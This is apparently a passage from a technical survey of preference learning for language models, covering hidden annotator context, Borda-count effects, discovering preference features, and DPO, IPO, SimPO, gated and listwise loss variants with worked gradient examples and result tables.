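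Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call an annotator's group *hidden context* because it affects the label but the reward model never receives it. They prove that, with hidden context, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average win rate against the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of this result. At the minimum of the loss, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the response's reward, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by actual win rate.

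The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for each response. Real reward models share parameters across responses, which can make the problem worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a linear reward model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

The Borda count can also overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins seven individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so red gets the highest reward even though blue is the first choice of three of the five people. If green were not an option, blue would win.

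Sometimes following the majority's preference does harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot most of whose users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. A chatbot trained on these users' comparisons would leave out information that matters a great deal to a minority. Regression on ratings would instead learn the average value of each response, if people's ratings reflect how much they care. But it would also give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

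If the effects of hidden context on different responses are independent and have the same distribution, the fitted reward generally still ranks responses by average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result and stresses the need for information about the annotators.

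Hidden context can leave detectable signs. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a distribution of rewards for each response, using Anthropic's data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they modeled each response's reward as a normal distribution, they estimated that the text itself explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for both together.

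The predicted distributions also helped with prompts designed to get around safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. One of the distributional models did so for 32% using average rewards, but for only 13% using the first percentile of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% with either method, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

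### Which feature earned the preference

A label doesn't identify the feature that made a response better. Suppose a reward model adds a points per unit of accuracy and b points per unit of length, and the chosen response in every training pair is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The margin is a + b, so a model that rewards only accuracy (a = 2, b = 0) has the same loss as one that rewards only length (a = 0, b = 2). Pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter would distinguish them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this problem with detail and polite tone, which the model may reward even where they are irrelevant if preferred responses often share them.

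One way to make rewards more readable is to have people rate named attributes and train a separate output for each. Three of the six reward models in *Poolwise* work this way, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used their helpfulness outputs. These models lost 0.36 to 0.42 rating points by selecting too many responses to some prompts and too few to others, compared with 0.43 to 0.48 for the pairwise models. The training data also differed, so the separate outputs may not explain the smaller losses.

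Ratings only cover attributes that someone chose in advance, so they can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to ask about. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead look for the attributes in the comparison data.

1. Convert both responses to numerical representations and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference using a few features from a larger set. Here a pair uses about four of 32.
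3. Have a language model describe each feature from example pairs, and discard descriptions that don't match the feature's values on other pairs.
4. Estimate how strongly each remaining feature predicts the label, holding the difference in length constant.

They applied this to seven datasets after removing most questions with objectively correct answers. The features captured about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. In a dataset where annotators had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, versus 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. The table shows some of the preferences they found.

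| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Complies with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
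| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Mixing LMArena with Anthropic's data would therefore combine opposite preferences about refusals. The sustainability result shows that features can mislead when read too literally. Most of these annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

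Movva and colleagues also used the features to correct the data, reversing the labels of up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which annotators had most clearly favoured unsafe content over a refusal. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%, with no clear loss elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the feature located the harmful labels, though reversing them replaces the annotators' preferences with the developer's. The method finds only correlations, and its text representations probably miss factual correctness.

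*Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis et al. (2025), instead compresses preference data into written principles. Movva and colleagues compared the two methods and found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their own.

Other projects look inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) identifies features that raise or lower the reward, such as one for ethical considerations. *SteerRM* (2026) finds features that respond to formatting and suppresses them without retraining the model, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses similar features to detect when paraphrasing a response changes the model's preference. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) trains a reward model with several specialised parts on ordinary comparisons, so that people can interpret each part by the subjects that activate it.

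### What a different loss can and cannot fix

A different loss can change how training uses the comparisons, either by giving the chosen response more weight or by reducing the influence of the reference policy. Chen and colleagues varied that influence by multiplying the reference term in DPO's loss by a factor between 0 and 2. The resulting models that moved furthest from the reference policy ranked more pairs correctly but had lower win rates, so correcting the ranking didn't by itself improve the answers.

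The loss can also change how training combines conflicting preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted Bradley-Terry loss that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, so that adding another paraphrase barely changes the rewards, but it needs a good measure of similarity between responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single reward with a *maximal lottery*, a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in majority comparisons. In the colour example, the lottery always selects blue. In the example with technical and plain explanations, it rules out only the clumsy response, because the comparisons don't show how much each group values its favourite.

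That information has to come from the data. Ratings, or comparisons between responses to different prompts, can help put prompts on a common scale. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. They find that two per annotator can reveal the mix of preferences under mild conditions. To separate quality from length or style, developers need pairs in which these features conflict, or annotators who explain their choices. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* takes the second approach by asking people which features they prefer as well as which example.

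## Correcting the pairwise loss

A different loss can change how training affects the chosen response, but it can't supply information that the comparisons lack. For a single pair, the loss affects training through the incentive coefficients d_w and d_l, which are the weights on the chosen and rejected gradients. DPO sets both to βσ(−βm), where m = a_w − a_l, and a_w and a_l are the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities relative to the reference policy.

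### Holding up the chosen response

The simplest correction adds ordinary supervised training on the chosen response:

−log σ(βm) − α·z_w.

This raises d_w to βσ(−βm) + α and leaves d_l unchanged. It needs no extra pass through the model, but α is hard to set because it stays constant while DPO's factor βσ(−βm) shrinks. In the earlier two-parameter example, the chosen response gains probability and the rejected one loses it only if d_w/d_l is between 1.5 and 2.17. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the ratio starts at 2. By the time the implicit reward gap reaches 3, the ratio is 11.5, so both responses gain probability.

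*Rethinking DPO* makes a similar criticism. In its toy problem with two response probabilities, values of α up to 0.1 left DPO's behaviour almost unchanged, α = 1 worked well, and α = 10 pulled the policy far from the reference.

These values also depend on whether the code averages or sums over tokens. If it averages the likelihood term but sums the log-probabilities in the DPO term, the added weight is α/L_w. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and a chosen response of 400 tokens, the starting ratio is then 1.05 instead of 21.

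DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference policy:

−log σ(βm − λβ·max(0, −a_w)).

The ratio d_w/d_l is 1 while the chosen response is above its reference probability and 1 + λ while it is below. In the two-parameter example with λ = 5, ignoring the common factor, the chosen log-probability falls by 0.5 in a step without the penalty and rises by 4.5 in a step with it. One penalised step in ten is therefore enough to keep the chosen response near its starting probability, while the rejected response's log-probability falls by 1 per step on average.

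The penalty doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can outweigh it. With λ = 5, implicit rewards of −1 for the chosen response and −9 for the rejected one give the same loss as 0 and −3. At a loss that low, both gradients are small, so training does little to raise the chosen response's probability again. *Rethinking DPO* points out that the loss still approaches its minimum whenever the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever non-zero probability the chosen response has.

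Its alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities. With an equal mixture, the ratio is 1 + exp(−a_l), which starts at 2 and reaches 21 when the rejected log-probability has fallen by 3. The mixture is always at least half the reference probability, which limits how much lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss. Therefore, if training uses a single pair and the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least half its starting probability. This guarantee does not cover interference from other pairs.

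### Limiting or rescaling the margin

IPO limits the margin itself. Azar, Guo and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023, were concerned about pairs that always receive the same label. As with reward models, the Bradley-Terry loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows. In DPO this also defeats the KL penalty, because the best policy gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of β. IPO instead minimises

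(m − 1/(2β))².

If a share p of judges prefers one response, DPO's best margin is log(p/(1 − p))/β and IPO's is (p − 0.5)/β. With β = 0.1, these are:

| Share preferring the response | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | unlimited | 5.0 |

IPO's two coefficients are both 2(1/(2β) − m), so their ratio is still 1 and both responses can still lose probability. The target margin only limits how long this continues. At β = 0.1 the coefficients start at 10, compared with 0.05 for DPO, so a learning rate or gradient-clipping threshold tuned for DPO may not suit IPO. IPO's coefficients also grow without limit for badly ranked pairs. A pair with a margin of −20 has a coefficient of 50, five times the starting value, whereas DPO's coefficient can at most double. A few mislabelled pairs can therefore dominate the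 gradient more easily in an IPO batch.

SimPO changes the scale by averaging each response's log-probability over its tokens:

−log σ(βz_w/L_w − βz_l/L_l − γ).

SimPO's ratio is L_l/L_w, as shown earlier. Whether this is the right correction depends on how the gradients of individual tokens combine. If they all have the same size and direction, a response's gradient grows in proportion to its length, and SimPO's ratio falls in the middle of the disentanglement band. If their directions are unrelated, the gradient grows only with the square root of length. When the rejected response is four times as long as the chosen one, SimPO's ratio is 4, but the middle of the band could be anywhere from 2 to 4. SimPO needs no reference policy, which saves computation and memory, but its loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point.

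Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, compared these losses on mathematics (GSM8K) and general instruction-following (AlpacaEval 2), using two models trained with UltraFeedback.

| Loss | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.8 | 12.5 | 38.7 | 15.5 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 8.9 | 46.9 | 8.1 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 9.4 | 22.7 | 14.2 |
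| SimPO | 22.2 | 20.8 | 31.5 | 20.3 |
| InfoPO | 32.1 | 21.6 | 49.1 | 26.6 |

CPO, which has a likelihood term, did much better than DPO at mathematics and worse at instruction-following. SimPO did better than DPO at instruction-following but not at mathematics, and IPO had no consistent advantage. CPO also drops the reference policy, so its results don't isolate the effect of the likelihood term. A likelihood term doesn't always hurt open-ended writing. When Xiao and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on summaries and dialogue, CPO's average win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were 2 to 4 points higher than DPO's.

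### Reweighting the two gradients

Reward calibration, by Chen and colleagues, who derived the disentanglement band, moves the ratio to the middle of the band. Let r be the current ratio d_w/d_l, and r* = ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ the target. With c = √(r*/r), the method replaces the two log-probabilities in any loss with

c·z_w + (1 − c)·[z_w] and z_l/c + (1 − 1/c)·[z_l],

where square brackets mark values that training treats as constants. Each expression still equals the original log-probability, so the loss has the same value. But the gradient multiplies d_w by c and divides d_l by c, which makes the new ratio c²r = r*.

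In the two-parameter example, DPO's ratio is 1, the target is 1.80 and c is 1.34. With the correction, one step raises the chosen log-probability by 0.23 and lowers the rejected one by 0.41, instead of lowering them by 0.5 and 1.75. The margin grows by 0.63 instead of 1.25, so it takes about twice as many such steps to reach the same margin.

Ratios from single pairs are noisy, so the method uses running averages of their logarithms. This makes the correction less precise for individual pairs, since it targets the band of a typical pair. The averaging period made little difference. The method estimates r* from the output layer alone, so it lengthened training on Mistral 7B only from 11 to 11.4 hours. On Pythia-410M, where all the weights were trainable, training time rose from 50 to 59 minutes.

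The next table gives average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. DIL-BCE and DDRO have separate terms for the two responses, and TI-DPO is a version of DPO that weights tokens by importance.

| Loss | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, calibrated | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| TI-DPO | 36.20 | 36.20 | 45.07 | 45.18 |
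| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

Calibration improved DPO on Mistral by 12 points mostly because the uncalibrated run had failed. It brought DPO up to the level that SimPO reached without calibration, and barely changed the runs that had already trained well. TI-DPO also weights the two gradients equally and did not fail, so equal weights alone can't explain the failure.

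There may be an error in the evaluation or the table, because the failed runs' scores are hard to explain. Uncalibrated DPO and DDRO have identical scores on three of the six tests (11.66, 29.12 and 22.70), which could happen if both models had collapsed to the same useless answers. But on GSM8K, DDRO scored zero while DPO scored 37.60, which is as good as the successful runs. A general collapse would have lowered DPO's mathematics score too.

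Results from other models give modest support. The gains on Qwen are mostly within the tests' standard errors. On Pythia-2.8B, calibration raised DPO's average over four tests from 26.9 to almost 29, and an AI judge preferred the calibrated model's answers to the uncalibrated model's 70.6% of the time. But the Pythia training used a learning rate more than 100 times as high as the other models' rates, so a lower rate might have prevented some of the damage that calibration repaired.

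Gated DPO acts only when the rejected response is already unlikely, which is when the squeezing effect is strongest. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, use the loss

−log σ(β(a_w − g·a_l)), with g = σ(50(s − τ)).

Here s measures how probable the rejected response is under the current policy, and training treats g as a constant. One version sets s to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with τ = 0.1. Another sets s to the tenth percentile of those probabilities, with τ = 0.005, so a few very unlikely tokens are enough to lower g.

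The gate multiplies d_l by g, so the ratio is 1/g. Since s cannot be negative, g is at least 0.007 in the whole-response version and 0.44 in the token-based version. The whole-response gate can therefore almost switch off the rejected gradient, but the token-based gate never raises the ratio above 2.3. When the rejected response has lost probability, the gate also shrinks the margin inside σ. This makes d_w larger than DPO's for the same policy and keeps the push on the chosen response strong for longer. On Pythia-410M, the average d_w fell by 43.5% over the first 4,500 training examples with DPO and by about 25% with either gate.

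The table shows how log-probabilities changed on held-out data after training Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | +14.45 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | +8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | +7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, whole response | +1.17 | −7.31 | +8.48 | −1.42 |
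| Gated DPO, token-based | +1.30 | −7.60 | +8.90 | −3.86 |
| Gated IPO, token-based | +1.22 | −6.69 | +7.91 | −2.76 |

IPO is the fairest comparison because it reached the same margin as the whole-response gate. The gate left the chosen response about 2 units higher than IPO did, and unrelated responses about 6 units higher. IPO had already avoided most of DPO's fall, so much of the benefit probably comes from keeping the margin smaller. Cal-DPO, which adds a separate target for each response, also raised the chosen response without a gate.

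Both gates raised the chosen log-probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The fall under ordinary DPO varied a lot, though. On the older LLaMA-7B, DPO lowered the chosen log-probability by only 0.06 with Anthropic's data and raised it by 1.13 with UltraFeedback. The runs made five or six passes through the data, so any fall had more time to accumulate than in the many recipes that use a single pass.

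Evidence about the answers themselves is limited. Mouiche and Bahi report that AI judges preferred the gated models in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. These comparisons used only 30 prompts, so the standard error of one win rate could be as large as nine percentage points, and the comparisons aren't independent because they share prompts. The gate requires almost no extra computation, but the best threshold τ differs between models and datasets.

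### Does DPO have a gradient imbalance?

Several papers give another reason for reweighting, which is that DPO pushes the rejected response down much harder than it pushes the chosen one up. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, call this the root cause of DPO's limitations. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the derivatives' sizes are in the ratio

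|∂loss/∂π_w| / |∂loss/∂π_l| = π_l/π_w.

*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chosen response of probability 0.10 and a rejected response of probability 0.02. The derivative for the rejected response is five times as large as the one for the chosen response.

The formula is correct, but training changes parameters, not probabilities. By the chain rule, the contribution of the chosen response to the parameter gradient is

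(∂loss/∂π_w) · ∇π_w = (−βσ(−βm)/π_w) · (π_w·s_w) = −βσ(−βm)·s_w.

The probability cancels when each derivative is multiplied by the gradient of its probability. Suppose βσ(−βm) is 0.05 in the example. The derivatives are −0.5 and 2.5, and the gradients of the two probabilities are 0.10·s_w and 0.02·s_l, so the products are −0.05·s_w and 0.05·s_l, which have equal weight. Xiao and colleagues argue that the rejected gradient becomes extremely large as π_l approaches zero, because DPO divides by π_l, but they leave out that ∇π_l shrinks in the same proportion.

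*AdaDPO* acknowledges that DPO's gradients with respect to log-probabilities are balanced by construction. Ma and colleagues prove that DPO moves the two responses' raw scores by equal and opposite amounts if the scores' gradients have equal lengths and are at right angles. They also suggest that the imbalance leads DPO to overrate responses outside the training data, but prove that a balanced loss would overrate them more under certain conditions.

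Two asymmetries remain, but neither supports weighting the responses by their probability ratio. The first is that s_w and s_l can differ in length. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 minus its probability, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. Unlikely responses therefore tend to have longer gradients, but this derivative never exceeds 1, even as the probability approaches zero. The second is that a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall indefinitely, so if the margin keeps growing, the rejected response's log-probability must eventually fall.

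The proposed losses can still help, because they change d_w/d_l. AdaDPO multiplies β for the chosen response by the ratio of the two responses' probability gains over the reference policy. In practice, it averages the log-probabilities over tokens and caps the multiplier at 2. For two responses of 200 tokens, a margin of 20 gives a multiplier of 1.11, and the cap takes effect only at a margin of about 139. So the correction is small unless β is low enough to allow large margins.

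The experiments with that cap are evidence against the balancing argument. If the benefit came from balance, loosening the cap should improve the results. With β = 0.01, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 instead fell from 44.2% with a cap of 2 to 40.5% with 2.5, 38.4% with 5 and 34.9% with 10. Ma and colleagues also found that full balancing often makes the gradient too large for stable training.

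With the cap at 2, AdaDPO's results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct were slightly better than DPO's. Its best length-controlled win rate was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO, and it was ahead in 13 of 16 combinations of learning rate and β, though in only nine without the length correction. AdaDPO scored slightly lower than DPO on Arena-Hard (41.5% against 42.9%) and about the same on MT-Bench.

Balanced-DPO, the main method of Ma and colleagues, multiplies β for the chosen response by λ_w and for the rejected one by 1 − λ_w, where

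λ_w = z_l/(z_w + z_l).

At the start of training, d_w/d_l is therefore z_l/z_w. If the two responses have the same average log-probability per token, this equals L_l/L_w, as in SimPO, so the method may work partly as a length correction. When the two log-probabilities are equal, λ_w is 0.5, and the loss is exactly DPO with half the β. On Llama 7B trained with SafeRLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and safety comparisons, Balanced-DPO raised the helpfulness score from −0.69 to 0.78 and lowered the harm score from −1.94 to −4.13. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the reweighting, because there was no DPO run at half the β.

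InfoPO changes the loss more:

−z_w + π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x).

Here d_w is always 1 and d_l is exp(a_l). The ratio d_w/d_l starts at 1 and reaches 20 when the rejected log-probability has fallen by 3, after which training is almost entirely supervised learning on the chosen response. Chen and colleagues list the same coefficients for the DIL-UKL loss. Gated DPO and Bounded-DPO also reduce the weight on rejected responses as they become unlikely. In the earlier table, InfoPO matched or approached CPO at mathematics and did best on AlpacaEval 2. These results suggest that reducing the weight in this way can work well, but they don't show that the original gradients were imbalanced.

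### What developers of open models have done

Developers have mostly kept DPO and made small changes to it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta masked the formatting tokens that mark the start and end of a message, excluding them from the loss on both responses. With those tokens included, models sometimes repeated text at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta attributed this to the loss pushing shared tokens up in one response and down in the other, which fits the earlier finding that shared text aligns the two gradients. Masking removes some of this shared text from the loss, which can widen the disentanglement band, and it requires no extra computation.

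Meta also added a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2 to keep the chosen response from losing probability. With Meta's β of 0.1, the chosen response's gradient weight would start at 5 times the rejected response's if the term sums over tokens, but only about 1.01 times if it averages over a 400-token response. Reproducing the recipe therefore requires the same normalisation as well as the same weight. Nvidia added a similar term when it trained Nemotron-4 340B the same year.

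The Allen Institute for AI chose a length-normalised version of DPO for Tülu 3, released in late 2024, after comparing it with ordinary DPO and SimPO. This loss divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length, which gives SimPO's ratio of L_l/L_w but keeps the reference policy. The institute's Olmo 3, released in late 2025, still has a DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, released in July 2025, uses anchored preference optimisation, a variant of DPO that gives more control over whether each response's probability rises or falls.

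## Training on ranked lists instead of pairs

All the corrections so far use two responses at a time. Developers often have more, because sampling several responses to one prompt takes little compute and a judge who has read the prompt can rank them all. A loss on the whole ranking uses more information from each prompt, so its gradient should be less noisy.

### A ranking as a series of choices

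The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It assumes that the judge picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those remaining, and so on until one is left. At each choice, a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the ranking has probability

P(1, 2, …, K) = Π_{k=1}^{K−1} exp(r_k) / (exp(r_k) + … + exp(r_K)).

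With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With three responses and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the correct order has probability 0.51 × 0.62 = 0.32, about twice the 1/6 expected by chance.

The DPO form replaces each reward with the implicit reward, v_i = β log(π_θ(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)). As Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, explain, the term β log Z(x) cancels at every choice, just as it does for a pair. The loss is

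−Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} [v_k − log(exp(v_k) + … + exp(v_K))].

Each response's weight in the gradient is a sum over the choices in the ranking. If the model gives response i probability p_i of winning a choice, that choice adds 1 − p_i to the response's weight if it wins and subtracts p_i if it loses. The parameters then move along β times the weighted sum of the log-probability gradients. The table shows the weights for four responses with equal implicit rewards.

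| | Ranked 1st | Ranked 2nd | Ranked 3rd | Ranked 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Best of the remaining three | 0 | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Better of the last two | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Plackett-Luce total | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| Total if split into six pairs | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

### How many comparisons a ranking is worth

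The Fisher information measures how precisely a label determines the rewards. Summed over the responses, it is (m − 1)/m for a choice among m equally good responses. A ranking of four can be treated as a choice among four, then three, then two, so it provides 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.92, compared with 1/2 for a single pair. One such ranking therefore provides as much information as about 3.8 independent comparisons.

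The six pairs implied by the ranking are not independent. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, so the third comparison adds nothing. A judge who wrongly puts a response last also gets up to three pairs wrong at once. With six independent labels, the variance of the summed gradient with respect to the rewards would be 6 × 0.5 = 3. With six pairs from one ranking, it is 1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5² = 5, so assuming independence underestimates the variance by 40%.

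The overlap between pairs grows with the length of the list. A ranking of eight responses implies 28 pairs but carries only as much information as 10.6 independent comparisons. If the code averages over pairs, a prompt with eight ranked responses also gets 28 times the weight of a prompt with two.

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses little information, though. Under the Plackett-Luce model, each pair on its own follows Bradley-Terry, so training on pairs still targets the right rewards. When the responses are equally good, the six pairs from a ranking of four carry as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons, after accounting for repeated errors. That is only 6% less than the whole ranking provides, so most of the gain comes from having four ranked responses, whichever loss is used.

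Rankings reduce the variance from labels and from the choice of pairs, but not the variance from differences between prompts. With a fixed budget of responses, using four per prompt instead of two halves the number of prompts, which doubles the variance from differences between them.

### The level of probability stays open

At each choice, the winner's weight is equal and opposite to the sum of the losers' weights, so the weights on the rewards add up to zero. As with pairs, the loss depends only on differences between rewards. If training lowers all four log-probabilities by 50, the loss doesn't change.

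Gradient entanglement therefore also remains. Suppose the top response's gradient has a squared length of 1, and its dot product is 1 with the second and third responses' gradients and 1.5 with the last one's. With the Plackett-Luce weights in the table, the top response's log-probability changes in proportion to 0.75 + 0.42 − 0.08 − 1.08 × 1.5 = −0.54. The step lowers the loss but makes the best of the four responses less likely. A longer list makes the estimate of this step less noisy but doesn't change its direction.

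### Whole rankings against the same rankings in pairs

The calculation above predicts that the two ways of using a ranking should perform almost equally well, and experiments support this. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) trained T5-large, an older 770-million-parameter model, on lists of eight responses. On TL;DR summaries, a larger model preferred the trained model's output to the reference summary 67.1% of the time with either the pairwise or the Plackett-Luce loss. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the pairwise loss reached 44.8% and Plackett-Luce 43.3%, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1 percentage point.

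In a more direct test, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, 2026) trained reward models for a simulated robot arm on GPT-5.6 Luna's rankings of camera images. They used either the Plackett-Luce loss on the full rankings or the pairwise loss on every pair the rankings implied, with the same list length, number of rankings and sampling method. The table gives the robot's average success rate over five seeds, with Plackett-Luce first and the pairwise loss second.

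| Images per ranking | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% / 83% | 40% / 44% | 22% / 36% |
| 4 | 86% / 84% | 48% / 52% | 41% / 45% |
| 5 | 81% / 89% | 54% / 47% | 26% / 7% |

Plackett-Luce did better in three of the nine comparisons. The largest difference in its favour, on the button task with five images, had a p-value of 0.045 before correction for multiple tests and 0.405 after. The standard errors ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points, so the experiment could not have detected an advantage of a few per cent.

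A reward model trained on the same number of single comparisons succeeded 89%, 39% and 38% of the time. In theory, a ranking of five equally good items is worth 5.4 comparisons, so the longer rankings should have helped. Perhaps something other than labels limited these robots, or the judge ranked five similar images less reliably than two.

Katkuri and colleagues cite a proof that the Plackett-Luce loss is more efficient than splitting rankings into pairs with unlimited data, but they also cite a later study in which splitting worked better in practice. This evidence doesn't make a strong case for switching from all pairs to Plackett-Luce.

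### Weighting pairs by their place in the list

The Plackett-Luce loss uses only the order of the responses, so it is the same for a list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 as for one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the order of the second list is close to arbitrary. LiPO-λ, which Liu and colleagues recommend, keeps the pairwise loss but weights each pair by how much it matters to the overall ranking. The weights come from web search, where the top results matter most.

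1. Sample eight responses per prompt, and have a ranking model estimate the probability that each one beats each of the others. A response's label ψ is its average win probability.
2. Order the responses by their current implicit rewards, and let τ_i be the position of response i.
3. Convert each label to a gain, G = 2^ψ − 1, and each position to a discount, 1/log(1 + τ).
4. Give each pair the weight |G_i − G_j| · |1/log(1 + τ_i) − 1/log(1 + τ_j)|.
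5. Multiply the pair's logistic loss by this weight, and add up over all pairs with different labels.

If the model already ranks both example lists correctly, the pair of best and worst responses gets 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second. For the same difference in gain, a pair in first and second place gets about 21 times the weight of a pair in seventh and eighth. The weights change during training because the positions come from the model's own scores. Each pair still pushes one response up and the other down equally, so the pushes sum to zero.

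With lists of eight, LiPO-λ beat both unweighted losses, scoring 68.3% on summaries and 47.9% on the helpfulness data, though the gain on summaries is within the confidence intervals. Human raters, shown one summary from each method, chose LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, compared with 19% for all pairs and 16% for Plackett-Luce. Most losses did better with lists longer than two, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew. On human-ranked lists of three, it scored 27.1% against 25.5% for all pairs, but the test had only 155 prompts and a standard error of about 3.6 points.

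These win rates don't show whether the weights reduced gradient variance. As with GapPO, uneven weights make averaging less effective, so LiPO-λ may have won because it concentrated on more useful pairs, even with a noisier gradient.

### Lists with scores

If a reward model has already scored the responses, the loss can use the scores directly. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LIRE*, convert the policy's log-probabilities into shares of the list,

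P_j = exp(z_j/T) / Σ_i exp(z_i/T),

and maximise the average reward under these shares. The weight on response j's gradient is P_j(R_j − average reward)/T. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and T = 1, the weights are 0.175, −0.045 and −0.13. They again sum to zero.

Unlike DPO, LIRE hardly raises the probability of a good response that is currently very unlikely, because that response's share is tiny. Complete responses often differ by 20 or more in log-probability. At T = 1, a difference of 20 leaves the less likely of two responses with a share of about two in a billion, while T = 10 leaves it with 12%. In tests on Alpaca-7B, an early open model, reward models scored LIRE above DPO and other methods. However, the main comparison used only pairs, so it provides little evidence about the value of lists.

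Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, apply a similar idea to responses that the policy has just generated. They define a response's share by how much its probability has changed since sampling, so all K shares start at 1/K. The target shares are proportional to exp(R/τ), and training minimises the KL divergence between target and actual shares. The weight on each response is

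target share − current share.

Suppose one of four responses is correct and τ is the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.43. The targets are 0.77 for the correct response and 0.077 for each of the others, so the weights at the first step are +0.52 and −0.17. If the policy makes several updates on the same batch, the weights shrink to zero as it reaches the targets. GRPO fixes its advantages when it scores the responses and relies on clipping to stop the policy from moving too far.

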